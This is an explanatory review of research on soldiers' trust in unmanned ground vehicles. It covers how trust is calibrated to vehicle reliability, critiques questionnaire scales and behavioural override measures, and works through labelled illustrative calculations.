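# Trust in an Unmanned Ground-Vehicle Teammate: How Experience Calibrates It and How Simulated Missions Measure It

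## What trust, reliance and calibration mean with an unmanned ground vehicle

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard that is driven remotely or does part of its work by itself. Armies want such vehicles for scouting, carrying supplies and bringing back the wounded. John (2026) reports in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* that in August 2026 the Army chose six vendors for prototypes that would carry supplies and casualties for infantry in close combat. When a vehicle does part of the work alone, the soldier responsible for it must repeatedly decide whether to step in. Trust is one influence on that decision. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined trust in factory controllers and cockpit automation well before they turned to ground robots.

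Suppose a squad leader has sent a small UGV ahead to scout the route to a building. He sees on his screen that it slows down at a gap in a wall, turns, and heads for a doorway he would not have chosen. His radio is busy and his men are waiting. He can let the vehicle go on, but if it misses a threat, his men may walk into that threat. He can also override it and drive it himself, which would leave him little attention for anything else.

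In *This is my robot*, Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) put 40 infantry Marines in roughly this position on an urban training range at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. While a small robot crossed a courtyard and entered a building to check it, each Marine sat at a workstation and counted blocks on one screen, with the robot's camera view on another. The counting stood in for the coordination that fills a squad leader's time. The Marine also had to decide when to send a fire team, the smallest unit in a squad, across the courtyard.

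### An attitude and a behaviour

In the most widely used definition, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. An operator would not need to trust the vehicle if they knew exactly what it was about to do, or if they had nothing to lose if it failed.

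Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the vehicle or following its advice. Lee and See connect it to trust through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. The operator's beliefs about the vehicle (it found the last three doorways) shape an attitude, which is trust. Trust shapes an intention (let it look for the fourth), and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect this process, including workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the automation on, the operator's confidence in their own skill, and lack of time.

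So how much someone relies on a robot doesn't always match how much he trusts it. The squad leader who is busy with his radio may let the robot drive itself, although he thinks poorly of it, because he has no hands free. A colleague who has driven these machines for years may believe the robot can reach the doorway but still take the controls because he is sure he would get there faster. An observer who logged only the overrides would wrongly conclude that the squad leader trusts the robot and the colleague distrusts it.

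The Camp Lejeune experiment gives a small example of this. Before the run, each Marine chose between driving the robot by remote control and letting it act autonomously; afterwards he filled in a trust questionnaire. The 21 who chose autonomy gave an average rating of 5.04 out of 7, against 4.69 for those who chose remote control. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a sample of 40 (p = .15). Yurkovich and colleagues also point out that they told everyone who chose remote control that it was out of order, which may have lowered those Marines' trust in the whole system.

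Definitions of trust differ in where they separate attitude from behaviour. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines trust as an operator's willingness to depend on the UGV when the mission could fail. His example is a UGV that must escape a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. Sensors along the roads detect the pursuer only occasionally, and a human supervisor can approve or reject the vehicle's plan, or set it to a more aggressive or more conservative style. Willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude, and Lee and See have a practical objection to defining trust this way: the closer the definition comes to behaviour, the more it mixes workload and self-confidence with trust. The difference may hardly matter for a supervisor with one vehicle and time to think, but it does matter for the squad leader, for whom defining trust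 as an attitude is more useful.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest, which are performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A soldier on his first day with a UGV has no record of its performance, but he has probably heard a good deal about its purpose. His trust may therefore begin as something like faith and only later become a judgement of the vehicle's record. Lee and See find this order in a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, whose operators had read a description of the automation's purpose and began with a high level of trust based on it.

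### When trust fits the machine

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the robot can do. Lee and See graph trust on the vertical axis against the machine's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above it show over-trust, where trust exceeds what the machine's performance warrants, and points below it show under-trust, which they call distrust. Raising trust is therefore not a goal in itself, although Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, find that some researchers still try to maximize it whatever the technology.

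A UGV's capability usually varies with conditions. For example, its reliability (the share of its tasks that it performs correctly) might be nine in ten on roads and four in ten in rubble. A squad leader who trusts it equally in both places may have the right level of trust on average, but too little on roads, where he steps in unnecessarily, and too much in rubble, where he fails to step in when he should. Lee and See use two further terms, resolution and specificity, for what his trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or to current conditions, rather than to the whole machine over the long run.

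Walker and colleagues, who write about self-driving cars, would measure experience by the different situations a driver has met, not just by hours or kilometres. Someone who has watched a car hold its lane round many wide motorway bends is still inexperienced, because he has seen it handle only one kind of bend. By the same reasoning, a month of road marches would do little to prepare a soldier for when the UGV enters a village.

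The usual names for failures of reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, and disuse means failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. With a UGV, misuse could mean leaving the scouting to the vehicle when dust has blinded its camera, and disuse could mean driving it by hand down a clear road while radio calls go unanswered. The operator is not always at fault. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the real danger was.

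Over-trust tends to lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but how much people rely on a robot does not always match how much they trust it. A squad leader who leaves a poorly performing robot unsupervised because he is overloaded is misusing it, even though he does not trust it at all.

Establishing whether trust is calibrated takes evidence about the machine as well as the person. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users of AI systems in South Korea and asked them, among other things, whether their trust matched the system's performance. Rehman acknowledges that, without an independent record of that performance, the study could measure only perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. A soldier's assurance that he knows when to trust his robot has the same weakness. Experiments with UGVs can do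 better, because researchers can count the vehicle's errors and score how well trust matches performance.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) illustrates how trust can be high without matching a robot's reliability. Simulated humans' trust was highest (73.2) with an unreliable robot in the scenario with the lowest task success (33.4%), and lowest (38.2) in the most productive scenario. No people took part, so the results are weak evidence about soldiers, and one might reasonably doubt a model in which the worst robot earns the most trust. Regardless of the model, judging whether trust is calibrated requires comparing the trust score with the robot's record.

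### Confidence in what?

"Confidence" has three senses in this research, and the squad leader can encounter all three within a minute. Self-confidence is his belief that he could do the scouting well without the robot, and it makes him more likely to take over, regardless of his opinion of the robot. Stated confidence is the robot's reported certainty about its own judgement. Israelsen's UGV, for instance, might display the probability that its plan will succeed. Decision confidence is how sure the squad leader is that he was right to let the robot continue or to stop it.

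These need not change together. A robot could display 95% confidence and be wrong half the time. A novice with little self-confidence may feel certain that leaving the driving to the machine was right. Lee and See cite a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators' trust in an automatic controller was independent of their self-confidence, so self-confidence is not simply the reverse of trust.

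### From remote control to supervised autonomy

How much an operator has to trust an unmanned ground vehicle depends on how much the vehicle does itself. In teleoperation, the operator drives it by remote control and makes all the judgements, so he mostly has to trust the hardware and the radio link. That link can be unreliable. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the U.S. Army was learning how close soldiers must stay to their robotic vehicles and how easily the link breaks; distance or a belt of trees can leave the signal too weak to carry the necessary data.

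Supervised autonomy is further along the range. The vehicle does some tasks by itself while a person watches and can step in. Yurkovich and colleagues quote Marine Corps guidance that uses the phrase for a set of abilities including obstacle avoidance, convoy following, navigating a pre-planned route and teleoperation. The guidance adds that full autonomy is not necessarily the goal. One vehicle may thus move up and down the range within a single mission, and trust that suits it in one mode may not suit it in the next. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a system "automated" if it follows fixed rules without deviation and "autonomous" if broader rules let it depart from the baseline.

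The Army has a practical reason to move away from pure remote control, because it requires a lot of people. In Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025), Lieutenant General Robert Rasch asks how to make control easy enough that one robot does not need four operators. The Army was then negotiating to put commercial autonomy software into two platoons of ground robots.

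The mode of control also affects what an operator can learn. Lee and See point out that people can judge an aid that highlights possible targets whether or not they act on it, but they can judge automation that carries out actions only while they rely on it. A soldier who always drives the UGV by hand never finds out how it would have driven, so nothing he sees will correct any mistaken distrust.

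### Tool or teammate

Military planners speak of "manned-unmanned teaming", and many researchers call the robot a teammate. Yurkovich and colleagues take the word literally. They think the robot should join its unit with basic skills, like a new infantry graduate, and learn the rest by training with its human teammates. They argue that a Marine who has to set the robot's speed and place in the formation becomes merely its controller, which defeats the purpose of teaming.

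In the book extract *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that designers should get beyond the idea of robots as teammates. He grants that people respond socially to robots, but says this doesn't mean robots should be social or human-like. Other designs might perform better by using what computers have and people lack, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors. Shneiderman criticises Clifford Nass's earlier work but approvingly quotes a later verdict by Nass and Victoria Groom: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." A speaker at a National Academies event on human-AI teaming (2023) disagreed, arguing that "teammate" never implied humanness and that a machine is not a tool merely because it deals with people differently from a human colleague.

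Much of the disagreement over calling a UGV a teammate is about what "teammate" means. A UGV under supervised autonomy can qualify if the word means only that soldier and vehicle depend on each other for a shared task, but not if it also implies loyalty or goodwill. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions beyond those its designers built into it, and that trust between people is mutual in a way that trust in a machine is not.

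Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had people run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they took for another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, it also mattered how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared. What people take their partner to be can change how they delegate even when the partner performs identically, which is a reason to use the label "teammate" carefully. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, finds that this perception shifts with experience and with the division of responsibility. For a vehicle that mostly follows a route a soldier has set, "tool"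 is the plainer description, because "teammate" expresses a hope about later machines.

### Where researchers study it

In a tabletop exercise, people plan or talk through a mission without moving any vehicles. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (2026) describes a leaders' course with a similar exercise, in which students plan as a company commander with robotic vehicles attached to the unit. The organisers control everything and nobody can get hurt, but nobody sees a vehicle fail either, so the exercise can reveal expectations but not much about reliance.

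In a virtual simulation, the operator works with a simulated vehicle. Researchers can give every participant the same failure at the same moment without physical risk, but they lose some realism. Lee and See call such a set-up a microworld, a simplified system that keeps the essentials and removes complexity for experimental control, and they warn that laboratory findings may not carry over to real operations. The low risk is also a theoretical problem, because their definition of trust requires vulnerability and an operator in a simulator has little to lose.

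The Wizard of Oz method uses a hidden person to control a robot that the participant believes to be autonomous. It lets researchers study a real machine on real ground before anyone has built the autonomy, and it is safer, but it means deceiving participants into crediting the robot with its driver's skill. At Camp Lejeune, a researcher drove the robot from out of sight, and for half the Marines a fake download appeared to load behaviours that they had "taught" it in a video game. Working on real ground also exposed the experiment to bad weather, which ended it early and left the sample smaller than planned. Yurkovich and colleagues also concede that the only risk came from each Marine's own wish to do well, and they suggest adding competition and rewards.

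In a force-on-force exercise, soldiers fight other soldiers without live ammunition. They face a thinking opponent, real terrain, and the ordinary hazards of vehicles and fatigue. However, no two runs are alike, so researchers struggle to determine what caused a change in trust. Large field trials may also have purposes other than studying trust. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, describes a soldier experiment with robotic combat vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas, whose stated purpose was to inform Army purchasing decisions.

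Live-fire exercises use real ammunition, which makes participants vulnerable in a way that no simulator can. They also give researchers the least control, because researchers cannot safely make an armed vehicle fail to see whether its operator notices.

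## Measuring trust by asking the operator

If trust is an attitude, the simplest way to find out how much a soldier trusts a UGV is to ask, but the answer depends a good deal on how the question is asked. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Kohn and colleagues (2021), who found 30 separate scales for trust in technology and a great many one-question measures. They worry that some popular scales may be flawed and that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questions without checking that the questions measure trust.

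### One rating, or a pair

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated processing plant, which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. The operators rated how much they trusted the controller and, separately, how confident they were in their own manual control. For a UGV, the two questions might be "How much do you trust the vehicle to reach the doorway?" and "How sure are you that you could drive it there yourself?"

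An experienced driver who trusts the vehicle might still take the controls because he trusts himself more. He might rate the vehicle 7 out of 10 and himself 9, and a researcher who has both answers can recognise this.

One-question trust ratings take seconds to complete, but respondents have to decide for themselves what "trust" covers, and there are no other answers to offset a careless one.

### The Jian scale

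The most widely used questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how they built it. They objected that existing questionnaires reflected their designers' theories, and wanted to start from the words people connect with trust.

Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 candidate words and suggested others, which left 96. Then 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. For trust in machines, the two sets of ratings had a strong negative correlation (r = −.95), and Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Another 30 people each rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 of the words. The researchers grouped the words by these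 ratings and wrote 12 statements from the groups.

Seven statements favour the system ("The system is dependable") and five count against it ("I am wary of the system"). The respondent rates each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

Participants in these studies judged words, and none of them operated a machine. The statement "The system is reliable" was based on a group of words that included "friendship" and "love". Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales find it unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during development. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and wanted someone to test it by degrading a working system and checking whether operators' ratings and their use of the system fell together.

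### Scoring a sheet

Suppose the squad leader fills in a shortened sheet of six Jian statements after the vehicle has scouted the building. The answers are invented.

| Statement | His answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | 3 | 5 |
| I am wary of the system | 5 | 3 |
| I am confident in the system | 5 | 5 |
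| The system is dependable | 4 | 4 |
| The system is reliable | 4 | 4 |

Agreeing with any of the top three statements expresses distrust, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 8. A 1 becomes 7, a 3 becomes 5 and a 5 becomes 3. The six scores then add up to 28, for a mean of about 4.7. Without the reversal, they would add up to 22, for a mean of about 3.7, and any suspicion the squad leader reported would raise the trust score instead of lowering it.

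An operator who reports being wary of the vehicle gives it a lower trust score, even though he may be wary because he has learnt that dust blinds its camera, which its supervisor ought to know. The statement about wariness also gave an odd result in one analysis by McGrath and colleagues, where answers to it grouped partly with the unfavourable statements and partly with the favourable ones.

Adding all the answers into one score assumes that trust and distrust form a single dimension, as Jian and colleagues concluded. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using 503 completed questionnaires from six studies in which people supervised a simulated vehicle and identified targets with an automated aid. They found that the answers fell into two related groups, trust and distrust, and recommend scoring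 each group separately. The squad leader would then score 4.3 for trust and 3.0 for distrust, with the distrust answers no longer reversed.

Using the combined score instead of the trust statements alone can change a result. In one of the six studies, which had 20 participants, the combined score was clearly lower when people had to fill in gaps in the aid's reasoning than when the aid filled them in (p < .01). The difference was only marginal on the trust statements alone (p < .06).

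McGrath and colleagues also found two groups, but they caution that the split may be an artefact of the reversed statements, since people may answer negative sentences differently regardless of content. Wright and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference is real. In the 20-person study, the aid's perceived reliability correlated with the trust statements in all four conditions, but with the distrust statements in only one. However, the sample is small, and awkward wording could produce the same pattern. Reporting both scores loses no information, because a reader can still combine them.

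### Does the form push answers upward?

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the Jian scale could itself bias people's answers. They found that the original form is skewed toward positive ratings, and their literature search showed that other researchers had been using it unaltered.

A constant upward bias would barely affect a comparison between two groups who fill in the same form, since it would raise both groups' scores, but it matters when someone reads a score by itself. At Camp Lejeune, the Marines who chose autonomy and those who chose remote control both averaged above the Jian scale's midpoint of 4. If the scale skews scores upward, those averages don't establish that the Marines trusted the robot more than they distrusted it.

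*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) points out that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation.

McGrath and colleagues have since tested the scale more fully. In each of two studies, 270 Americans recruited online read a short scenario about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. The first study varied how well the system performed, and the second varied its integrity. Scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better system, a very large gap. They also predicted how strongly people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But participants never had to act on those recommendations, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people may not always do what they intend.

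### Questionnaires made for robots and for military systems

Kristin Schaefer designed her Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for "human-robot interaction") specifically for robots. It has 40 items, and a short version has 14. The respondent estimates what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, act consistently or malfunction. The scorer subtracts the answers to unfavourable items, such as malfunctioning, from 100 and then averages all the scores. Percentages make the answers easier to compare with the robot's record. A soldier who expects the vehicle to succeed 90% of the time is too optimistic if it succeeds only 60% of the time.

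Yagoda (2011), in *What! You Want Me to Trust a Robot?*, designed a scale that covers the whole team around the robot. The finished *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* has 37 statements, including "The sensor data is dependable" and "Team backup is reliable", with a "not applicable" option for roles that a team may lack. Only eight statements concern the robotic system itself, so a low total could mean that the soldier trusts the vehicle but doubts his supervisor.

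Yagoda had 11 specialists judge which topics belonged on the scale, using a ratio Lawshe devised in 1975. If *n* of *N* judges call a topic essential, the ratio is (*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2). With 11 judges it has to reach .59, which requires nine of them to call the topic essential. Yagoda offered five possible answers instead of Lawshe's three, and so replaced *N*/2 with *N*/4 for topics rated "essential", but kept the .59 threshold. Five of the 11 judges are then enough, so the specialists' endorsement is weaker than the threshold suggests.

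The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the U.S. government. Four of its nine statements concern the respondent's understanding of the system and its limitations, and five concern the system's performance, such as whether it performs consistently. The scale avoids words like "deceptive" and "underhanded", which are odd to apply to a vehicle following a route. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the scale in 2020 and found the same two parts, understanding and performance, in the answers of a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one.

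Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, then compared TOAST scores with people's actual choices. In an online task, 294 people sorted pictures of live cartridges from pictures of empty casings. They could hand the sorting to an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. They answered TOAST before training, after a phase in which they chose whether to use the helper for each picture, and after a phase in which they made that choice for four pictures at once. Their final TOAST scores did not correlate with how much they had come to rely on the helper.

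One trust questionnaire has predicted what people say they would do, but another, TOAST, has failed to predict what people did. A commander therefore could not safely infer from a TOAST score how often a soldier will leave the vehicle alone. TOAST may still measure trust well, because reliance has other causes. For example, someone may hand over a task out of boredom, as Porter and Fealing note.

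### During the mission or after it

Most researchers give out the questionnaire once, at the end. An operator who trusted the vehicle steadily for an hour might then give the same ratings as one who lost trust when it hit a wall and slowly regained it.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid and rated their trust on a continuous scale after every trial. The ratings showed that a trial's outcome biased how people adjusted their trust, which a single questionnaire after trial 40 could not have revealed. But if an operator's trust drops in minute 20, the researcher can't tell from the rating alone whether the operator thinks the vehicle is blind, slow or badly connected.

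Interrupting a mission to ask about trust changes the mission. While the squad leader reads a pop-up, he isn't watching the vehicle or answering his radio. If the simulation pauses for him, he gets a rest and time to think that he would not get in the field. Repeated questions about trust may also prompt him to check on the vehicle more often. McGrath and colleagues saw the same problem with a 12-item scale and cut it to three statements, which cover confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. In two further scenario studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form also separated good systems from bad ones.

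Giving a long questionnaire many times may also produce careless answers. Wright and colleagues excluded 101 of 604 questionnaires because they were incomplete, had the same answer for every item, contained contradictory answers, were finished in a few seconds, or were filled in by stand-ins for missing participants. Of the 101, 95 came from one study, which gave the questionnaire as many as 22 times. That study was also the only one with stand-ins, so boredom cannot explain all of the exclusions.

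Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, offer a way to choose. They judge each measure by eight criteria:

- sensitivity, or how readily it picks up levels of trust
- diagnosticity, or how well it explains them
- selectivity, or how well it separates trust from other things
- unobtrusiveness
- how often it yields data
- how consistent the scores are
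- what it costs
- how much work it takes to collect and analyse

No single measure does well on all eight, so they combine several. In their 60-minute simulated search-and-rescue mission, the participant works with drones and ground vehicles, and one of the machines fails at about minute 10, 30 or 50. Every ten minutes, the participant answers a single pop-up question about trust "from this point on" for each machine and for the team as a whole. The participant also completes an eight-item scale before the mission, halfway through and afterwards. They chose not to use the Jian scale because its makers never sorted the statements into named dimensions, which makes it hard to tell what kind of trust has changed.

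The frequent rating can show when trust drops, and the longer scale can help explain why. Ficke and colleagues were still collecting data when they published, so they based their scheme on argument and earlier literature. For missions that divide naturally into stages, a less demanding compromise is to have participants fill in the scale between trials, as Wright and colleagues did in their studies.

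### What the number leaves out

A trust score can't show whether an operator's trust is calibrated unless the vehicle's record is also known. An average of 6 out of 7 may suit a vehicle that spots nine threats in ten but be far too high for one that spots four in ten. Even with that record, nobody has established which score on a seven-point scale matches 90% reliability. McGrath and colleagues showed that scores rise when a system is better, as calibration requires, but not whether they rise by the right amount. Schaefer's percentages come closer to measuring calibration, provided that the soldier and the researcher count the same things as success.

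Another difficulty is who took part in the studies behind the scales. Jian and colleagues studied students, and McGrath and colleagues studied online volunteers reading about apps and cars. Some of TOAST's respondents were affiliated with the military, but answering a questionnaire as a member of the military is very different from depending on a vehicle under fire. Yagoda even changed "mission" to "operation" on one specialist's advice, to avoid a military tone.

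Some questionnaire statements may mean something different in combat. One statement in Jian's questionnaire is "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome", and agreeing with it counts as distrust. A soldier answering about an armed vehicle might agree because he expects it to hit the enemy, and his confidence in the weapon would then lower his trust score.

One remedy is to ask about the particular machine and task, as Army researchers have begun to do with a survey for AI-enabled weapons. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, reports that pilot answers were easier to interpret when the questions were tied to a specific situation, such as an unverified email that appears to come from the company's IT team. However, some respondents seem to have copied and pasted their answers.

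## Measuring trust and calibration from what the operator does

Researchers can log operators' actions throughout a mission without interrupting them to ask about trust. Walker and colleagues find that trust measures often lack objectivity, reliability and validity, which makes a simple count of button presses attractive, although operators also press buttons for reasons other than trust.

### Four signs and what else could cause them

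Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, describe a simulator in which one person supervises an armed UGV on a reconnaissance mission. The vehicle selects targets and fires at them on its own, and the operator can take over if it is slow or fails. An operator could override the vehicle without distrusting it, because Freedy and colleagues told operators to override only when they thought it would shorten the mission. An operator following that instruction would take over from a vehicle he fully expected to succeed if he thought he could do the job faster. He also had to report each target override to the experimenter, which might have discouraged him from overriding a vehicle he doubted.

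Freedy and colleagues also treat the distance an operator drives by hand as an objective measure of trust, because he has to switch off the autonomy to do it. In their simulator, though, the vehicle shot more accurately when it was closer to the enemy. An operator who noticed this might drive the vehicle 50 metres forward and then let it fire. Those 50 metres would count as distrust, even though he drove them to improve the vehicle's aim and still relied on it to shoot. Their chart of manual distance also has an axis labelled in seconds, so it is unclear whether they measured distance or time, and a cautious driver would take longer to cover the same distance.

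An operator who rarely glances at the robot's screen may trust the robot, or may be too busy to look. An operator who glances often may distrust the robot, but may also be using its camera to follow the rest of the mission.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, studied a related kind of checking. In their simulation, 28 people searched for tornado survivors with four or eight drones, while software suggested flight paths that alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants could read each suggestion before deciding, or accept or reject it unread. Hartzler and colleagues took unread acceptance as a sign of high trust, reading as moderately low trust, and unread rejection as very low trust. Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 by pressing keys as they worked.

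Participants accepted suggestions unread more often when their latest trust rating was high. But they read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 unread. The test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which makes the link look more certain than it is.

Hartzler and colleagues think that participants checked so often because their workload was fairly low. They warn that constant overload would force operators to accept suggestions even when their trust is low. An experimenter can try to separate the effects of trust and overload by adding work while keeping the robot's reliability the same. If operators then glance less often but their trust ratings don't change, overload is the likelier cause. Doubling the number of drones in this experiment did not detectably change either the ratings or the responses, so participants were probably never overloaded. An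 eye tracker could help because it can record both where the operator is looking and pupil size, which Hartzler and colleagues used to estimate workload.

Performance on a second task has a similar problem. A Marine at Camp Lejeune who counted his blocks accurately may have trusted the robot enough to look away from it. He may also have been good at counting, or decided that the count mattered more than the robot.

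Measuring how well each person does the second task without the robot removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose one Marine counts 40 blocks a minute when counting is his only task and 30 while supervising the robot, and another goes from 24 to 22. The first still has the higher count, but supervising the robot reduced his output by a quarter and the other man's by only a twelfth. The second man may trust the robot more, or he may be neglecting it. To tell which, the experimenter would need to check whether he noticed when the robot failed.

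### Weighing overrides against expected loss

Whether an override was sensible depends on what would have happened without it. Freedy and colleagues tried to build this into a single number, the relative expected loss:

REL = Σ(Pᵢ × Cᵢ) / K

The sum runs over all trials, and K is the number of times the operator overrode the robot. The paper calls Pᵢ × Cᵢ the expected loss from leaving the robot in control on trial *i*, but does not define P and C separately. Presumably, P is the probability that the robot fails and C is the loss if it does. If missing an enemy loses 100 points, a 5% chance of a miss gives an expected loss of 5 points, and a 30% chance gives 30.

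*Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration* (Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues, 2007) describes the measure as based on decision analysis, in which a rational operator considers the robot's past behaviour and the risk when deciding whether to leave it in control. A high REL means the operator overrode the robot rarely given the danger involved, which suggests over-trust, and a low REL suggests under-trust.

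The score works poorly on a simple example. Suppose an operator completes four trials with expected losses of 5, 5, 30 and 30, a total of 70. The table gives REL for four invented operators.

| Overrides in the four trials | REL | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 7 | Stepped in only when there was little danger |
| 0, 0, 5, 5 | 7 | Stepped in only when there was a lot of danger |
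| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.75 | Stepped in constantly |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | Never stepped in |

The top two operators behaved in opposite ways but have the same score, because the formula adds up the losses and the overrides before comparing them. The operator who never stepped in may be the clearest case of over-trust, but he has no score because the formula would divide by zero. REL also depends on the mission. If every expected loss were half as large, ten overrides would give 3.5 instead of 7, even if the operator did the same things.

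Freedy and colleagues also plotted each trial separately, with expected loss on the horizontal axis and an override score on the vertical axis. This does separate the top two operators. Over-trust means few overrides at high expected loss, and under-trust means many at low loss. Proper trust means few overrides at low loss and many at high loss. The man who stepped in only during the safe trials would show under-trust in those two trials and over-trust in the other two.

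The published plot has three distinct clusters, but all the points came from one participant, who controlled the vehicle under a wide range of conditions. Freedy and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the plotted data and present the three categories as concepts for later experiments to test. The plot shows that one person's trials can be sorted this way, but it does not validate the categories as a measure of trust.

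According to the text, the horizontal axis shows the full REL formula, which already includes K. A dangerous trial with an expected loss of 30 and five overrides would then be plotted at 30 ÷ 5 = 6, where proper trust would look like under-trust because the trial would appear safe, with too many overrides. Perhaps the plot shows P × C and the text cites the wrong equation. The vertical axis is also unclear, since it runs to 700 and the paper does not explain how it turns overrides into a score.

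For training, Freedy and colleagues suggest having an expert use the system and treating his cluster of points as the standard. A trainee's distance from that cluster would then show what feedback he needs. This makes sense if the trainee can drive as well as the expert. A less skilled trainee who copied the expert's overrides would sometimes take over when the robot would have done better.

### Accepting the right reports

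Expected loss measures how risky it was to leave the robot alone, but not whether the robot was wrong when the operator stepped in. Researchers can check that directly if they know which of the robot's reports were right.

Suppose a UGV sends 100 reports about which doorways are clear, and 80 of them are right. The operator accepts 70 of the 80 right reports and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. His over-reliance is 60%, the share of wrong reports he accepted, and his under-reliance is 12.5%, the share of right reports he rejected. If we compared only his overall acceptance rate of 82% with the robot's 80% accuracy, his reliance would seem almost perfectly calibrated.

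Altogether he made 78 correct decisions (70 right reports accepted and eight wrong ones rejected). He would have made 80 by accepting every report. His checking may still have been worthwhile, because it caught eight errors while causing ten needless rejections. It was worthwhile if accepting a wrong report does more than 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is surely true when men are about to walk through the doorway.

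Matching the acceptance rate to the robot's reliability isn't a sensible goal in itself. If 80 of the robot's 100 reports are right, an operator who accepts 80% of them at random will, on average, accept 64 right ones and reject four wrong ones. That is 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if he accepted every report without checking.

Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, gives a way to separate an operator's judgement from his general willingness to accept. Imagine that each report strikes the operator as more or less convincing. Right reports form one bell curve of convincingness and wrong reports form another, usually lower and overlapping with it. The operator accepts any report above some cut-off. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

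*d′* = z(share of right reports accepted) − z(share of wrong reports accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this operator, z(0.875) is about 1.15 and z(0.60) is about 0.25, so *d′* is about 0.9. A *d′* of zero would mean he could not tell right reports from wrong ones.

The table compares him with two other invented operators who also accept 82 reports.

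| Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Errors that pass | Correct decisions | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 78 | 0.9 |
| 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 94 | 2.8 |
| 66 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 70 | 0.1 |

An observer who looked only at the acceptance rate could not tell these three apart.

A low *d′* may occur because the robot's camera is too poor for anyone to recognise its errors, not because the operator is careless. *d′* also doesn't measure how much he trusts the robot. If his trust rose while his ability to spot errors stayed the same, he would lower his cut-off and accept more correct and incorrect reports, but *d′* would not change. The cut-off may be a better sign of trust, although it also depends on how serious he thinks each kind of mistake is.

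In a related distinction, Hartzler and colleagues hold that accepting a suggestion after reading it reflects what the person read, and only the decision whether to read it reflects trust. By that reasoning, when an operator carefully inspects a report before accepting it, his acceptance reflects his judgement of the report, while how often he skips the inspection reflects his trust. A researcher would therefore want to record both acceptances after inspection and skipped inspections.

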